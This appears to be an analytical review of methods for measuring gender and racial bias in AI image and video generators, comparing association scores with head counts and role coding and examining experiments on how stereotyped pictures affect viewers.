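Counts of who appears in pictures can be compared with workforce statistics. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) puts Google Images and US workforce statistics on the same scale, from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.08 (54% men) in the workforce and 0.15 (57.5% men) in the images. Google's pictures overstated the share of men by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Whether pictures should match the workforce is a choice between norms, which correlations and counts can't settle.

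### Does a bias score predict behaviour in other tasks?

Researchers who study text models distinguish intrinsic bias, measured in a model's embeddings, from application bias, measured in what a system does. Intrinsic measures take less work, so it would be convenient if they predicted application bias.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between WEAT-style scores and application bias that held across tasks and languages. The later study with matched word lists found that WEAT can predict bias in one task and hardly predict it in another. An evaluator would have to show that the scores predict bias separately for each use.

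In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate and colleagues find that intrinsic bias in encoders for images and text correlates with performance, meaning how well an encoder does its tasks rather than how fairly it treats people. An encoder could become better at recognising objects while its associations grow stronger, without making any application more biased. The result therefore does not show that association scores predict discrimination, and it is compatible with the earlier finding it seems to contradict.

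If more capable encoders tend to have stronger social associations, an evaluator who scores a generator with CLIP could get higher bias scores for the same pictures after switching to a better version.

Neither study tested a generator. The closest equivalent would be checking whether a score from plain portraits predicts what the generator does with other requests, such as who gets which role in an advertisement or a comic. VEAT's follow-up with natural scenes does a little of this, but it covered only a few occupations and awards, all with a known lean. An evaluator would need dozens of occupations, including some with weak or unexpected scores, to find out how well portrait scores predict what appears in scenes.

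### Do biased pictures change viewers?

Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 423 people in the United States to three groups. One group searched Google for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each, another uploaded descriptions of the same occupations from Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. On a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is the strongest possible, the picture group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that searching for pictures caused the increase, although it was small.

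Across occupations, the gender balance of what people uploaded correlated at 0.79 with their ratings. A count therefore appears to predict the ratings well, but the correlation could be high even if the pictures had no effect. People chose what to upload, and someone who already thinks of nurses as women may be more likely to pick a picture of a woman.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw the generated headshots then chose the white man more often than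 before, while a control group that saw abstract patterns did not.

This is direct evidence that a generator's defaults can influence a judgement, but participants made that judgement soon after seeing the pictures, and it was about something closely related to them. Some participants may have treated the headshots as information about who does the job. The experiment does not show that they would hire differently a week later.

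Asking viewers whether pictures have influenced them would be a poor substitute for an experiment. In another of Glickman and Sharot's studies, people estimated the movement of dots with help from several algorithms. They believed an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the measured influence of the two was the same.

The largest set of experiments gave less consistent results. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) showed people four Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each of 12 occupations and controlled how many fitted the gender stereotype. The 1,881 participants in the analysis then took an IAT that compares how strongly people associate men and women with brilliance and friendliness. The table shows the average IAT scores, where a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

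| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects such as books and phones | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four pictures fitted the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three of four fitted | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradicted the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures | | 0.18 | |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the scores. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered them significantly in the first study. In the second study, these pictures produced significantly lower scores than no pictures (p = 0.049), but not significantly lower scores than pictures of objects. In the third, they did not lower the scores at all. Pooling the three comparisons with objects gives an effect of about d = 0.11, with a margin of error of about ±0.12, so the effect may be zero.

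Sim and colleagues suggest that 48 stereotyped pictures may be too few to strengthen an association that most people already have. This is plausible, and years of exposure could have a larger effect. They also found that frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, but this could have many causes other than the pictures. IAT scores are also a limited outcome measure, because they predict behaviour only weakly. Explicit beliefs about brilliance did not change in either study that measured them.

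Hiring decisions would be a more useful outcome to measure than any rating or IAT score, because they are closer to the harm that evaluators worry about. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw stereotyped search results favoured men more when hiring than people who saw less stereotyped results. The pictures in that study came from a search engine, not an image generator.

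None of these experiments used a T2IAT, VEAT or warmth and competence score to predict the effect on viewers. Sim and colleagues used a WEAT-style score only to choose gender-neutral objects for the control pictures. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* comes a little closer, because its four experiments on first impressions used 48 character traits that people had already rated for how strongly they fit male and female stereotypes. But those ratings describe words, not generated pictures. So we have some evidence that skewed pictures can affect people, but none that a picture set with a higher association score affects them more.

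### What viewers find fitting

Viewers may also prefer the pictures a metric penalises. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025), 17 people in the United States described how they imagined, for example, a manager or a French person, and then looked at generated pictures. They often found stereotyped pictures more fitting. One participant expected to see a French person among narrow streets and balconies, perhaps with the Eiffel Tower in view. Several also said they wanted more diversity, and some worried that generators would entrench stereotypes.

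The participants then compared pictures from the original prompts with pictures from prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to avoid stereotypes. They preferred the new pictures in 47% of 153 comparisons and the originals in 43%, with no clear preference in the rest. With only 17 participants, the true preference could be moderately in either direction. The pictures also covered subjects ranging from nationalities to adjectives, so the result is weak evidence about any one kind of stereotype.

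Sim and colleagues asked participants in their third study to choose a policy for pictures of occupations. Among them, 44% wanted the real proportions of men and women, 32% wanted equal numbers, and only 1.3% wanted exaggerated differences. People can therefore find a stereotyped picture fitting and still reject a generator that exaggerates. Neither how fitting people find a picture nor which policy they prefer measures harm, since a picture may be more persuasive because it seems natural, and the people it misrepresents may judge it differently.

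### Counting people and coding roles

The simplest alternative to an association score for video is to label the people in each clip. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) does this with a framework called VideoBiasEval. It contains 42 prompts describing a person's activity, such as baking cookies in a kitchen, and 294 that add one of seven ethnicities to the same activities. Three vision-language models label the apparent gender and ethnicity of the main character in 16 frames of each clip.

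Cai and colleagues used these counts to trace the source of a skew. Developers often improve a video generator by collecting people's choices between pictures, training a "reward model" to predict those choices, and tuning the generator to score well on that model. The two collections of human choices in the study favoured white people, the reward models amplified the skew, and tuning passed it on to the videos. A developer could respond by changing the mix of people in the collections, as the researchers also tried.

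Labelling each frame also preserves information that VEAT loses by averaging the frames. A clip in which a character looks like a man in the first half and a woman in the second could get much the same VEAT score as one in which the character looks androgynous throughout. VideoBiasEval measures how stable the labels are within a clip. The tuned generators produced more stable characters, and their videos were also more consistently stereotyped.

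Neither VEAT nor a count of people would show who does what to whom. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, using prompts that describe two people without saying which one has a certain trait. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and one of them is struggling with the app. The researchers requested a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic for each prompt, in English and Korean, then judged by eye whether each result followed the stereotype, reversed it or left the question open. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 390 (kappa = 0.98).

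Park and colleagues conclude that comics and storyboards reveal more bias than photos, but their published figures support a different interpretation. The table averages those figures over four commercial generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro.

| Format | Followed the stereotype | Reversed it | Left it open | Stereotyped share of pictures that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
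| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Comics followed the stereotype more often than photos did (44% against 26%) because more of them either followed or reversed it. They reversed it more than three times as often as photos did. Among the pictures that did either, the share that followed the stereotype fell from 70% in photos to 54% in comics. The rise from 26% to 44% still matters to someone counting harmful pictures, since a comic that mocks a grandfather may do harm, but it is not evidence that the generators lean more towards stereotypes when they tell a story.

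The researchers' descriptions of the stories include details that a count of roles leaves out. When a truck driver failed at a task, the pictures showed confusion or incompetence, but when an optometrist failed, they showed the optometrist busy with work. Park and colleagues also examined 24 videos from Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, of which 14 followed the stereotype and 10 reversed it. In one of the Veo videos, canned laughter followed the truck driver's failure. Neither CLIP, which doesn't process sound, nor a table of who failed would capture that laughter.

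Human coding of this kind is slow, and software is not yet a good replacement. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the human labels for 69.5% of the commercial generators' pictures. It matched 92.7% for two open generators, but that figure is misleading. Those generators mostly left out the details in the prompts, and the human label for 93.6% of their pictures was "cannot be determined", so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored higher than Gemini.

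### Where counting falls short

Counts are based on how people look to a coder, not who they are. People in generated pictures have no gender identity that a coder could mislabel, but the coding categories still limit what an evaluator can find. The judges in VideoBiasEval must label every character as a man or a woman, and Guilbeault and colleagues excluded the 2% of labels that were "non-binary". Counts like these cannot show whether a generator ever depicts non-binary people.

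Software adds its own errors. Suppose half the people in a set of pictures are women, and a classifier mistakes 10% of the women for men and 2% of the men for women. The measured share of men is then

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 54%

so a balanced generator appears to favour men. Guilbeault and colleagues found a difference in this direction with real pictures, where women's under-representation looked worse when software classified the faces.

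Using several judges improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If two of them always agree, they decide every vote, and accuracy stays at 90%. Two of the three models in VideoBiasEval are versions of Qwen, so they may share some errors.

A head count also doesn't measure how people look. In the occupational pictures that *Bias in Generative AI* examined, women looked younger than men, and men looked angrier.

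That gap is the best argument for an association score. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about text models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. These models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have biased associations. In VEAT's pleasantness tests, the prompt names the group, so every clip of "an African American man" should show one, and counting who appears should reveal no bias. The large difference in pleasantness between clips of African American and European American men could be important, and counting cannot measure it.

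Whether a score adds anything to a count is a question about incremental validity. If a count correlates with some outcome at r₁, a score correlates with it at r₂, and the two correlate with each other at c, adding the score explains this much extra variance:

(r₂ − r₁ × c)² / (1 − c²)

Suppose the head count correlates at 0.30 with how often viewers choose a man for a job, and the stereotype score correlates at 0.28. If the score and the count correlate with each other at 0.90, the score explains only 0.05% more of the variance in viewers' choices than the count does alone. If they correlate at 0.30, it explains about 4% more. A score that closely tracks head counts therefore takes more work than counting and adds very little to the prediction. A score that measures portrayal could be useful even if its own correlation with the outcome is modest.

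No study has estimated these numbers for a generator. For occupations, the evidence favours counting. VEAT compared its scores with counts of men, and where the two disagreed, as with doctors, the count was right about who appeared. VEAT's scores could add information about how people are portrayed, but nobody has confirmed that viewers see the difference they measure. Measuring apparent age and smiling directly, or asking people to rate the faces, would give results that are easier to interpret.

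An experiment on hiring choices could test whether the scores add to counting by showing viewers sets of pictures with equal numbers of men and women but very different association scores. If viewers' choices differed in line with the scores, the scores would have predicted something that counting could not.

### When a score guides a fix

Developers may use a score to decide whether a fix has worked. Sun and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to ask Sora for unbiased output free of stereotypes, and it moved every occupation and award score towards women and Black people.

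This brought the scores closer to zero where Sora had favoured men or white people, but further from zero where it had favoured women. The clips of nurses, elementary school teachers and Nobel Peace Prize winners became more strongly associated with women. The gender score for the Nobel Peace Prize winners went from −0.10 to −0.23 with one version of the sentence and −0.26 with the other.

The results for race are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues found that Sora's clips for all five jobs labelled as Black leaned towards European Americans before the instruction, which reversed the lean for several of them. They write that the instruction made bias worse for janitors and postal workers, which they call scenarios already associated with Black people. That description fits the stereotype of the jobs better than it fits Sora's clips. A reversal from 0.27 to −0.20, for example, would leave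 the score slightly closer to zero, which someone who wants equal shares could call an improvement. Someone who wants to match the workforce, where about 18% of janitors and 20% of postal workers are Black, could say that the instruction overshot.

The two versions of the instruction differed by one word, "response" or "output". Only the version with "output" significantly reduced the race scores for awards, so developers who tested different versions would have drawn different conclusions.

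An average across occupations can improve even when the stereotype gets worse for some of them. Suppose a generator has gender scores of 0.6 for five jobs and −0.6 for two others, where negative scores mean a lean towards women, and an instruction lowers every score by 0.5. The five jobs fall to 0.1 and the other two to −1.1. The average distance from zero improves from 0.60 to 0.39, although the stereotype has nearly doubled for the two jobs that already leaned towards women. Head counts have the same problem, so developers should check every occupation separately whichever measure they use.

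Sun and colleagues treat scores between −0.2 and 0.2 as neutral, a range that includes the misleading original score for doctors. A developer who adjusted prompts until VEAT's score reached zero could also stop with almost no women on screen, which a head count would reveal. Sun and colleagues report no head counts for the clips made with the debiasing instruction, so we do not know how many women or Black people the instruction added.

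Barve and colleagues used a score to guide a more elaborate repair. GPT-4o answered a list of yes-or-no questions about stereotypes in each set of pictures, and they called the share of yes answers the "Social Stereotype Index". GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts and answered the same questions about the new pictures. The index fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for occupations and 51% for adjectives.

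The same model judged the pictures and wrote the new prompts, so the scores may have improved partly because the prompts fitted the model's own idea of an unstereotyped picture. Two of the researchers checked its answers for 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of them, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. But the new pictures of dietitians still showed only women, though in more public settings, and those of furious people still showed only men. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, partly because the new pictures no longer clearly showed a felon.
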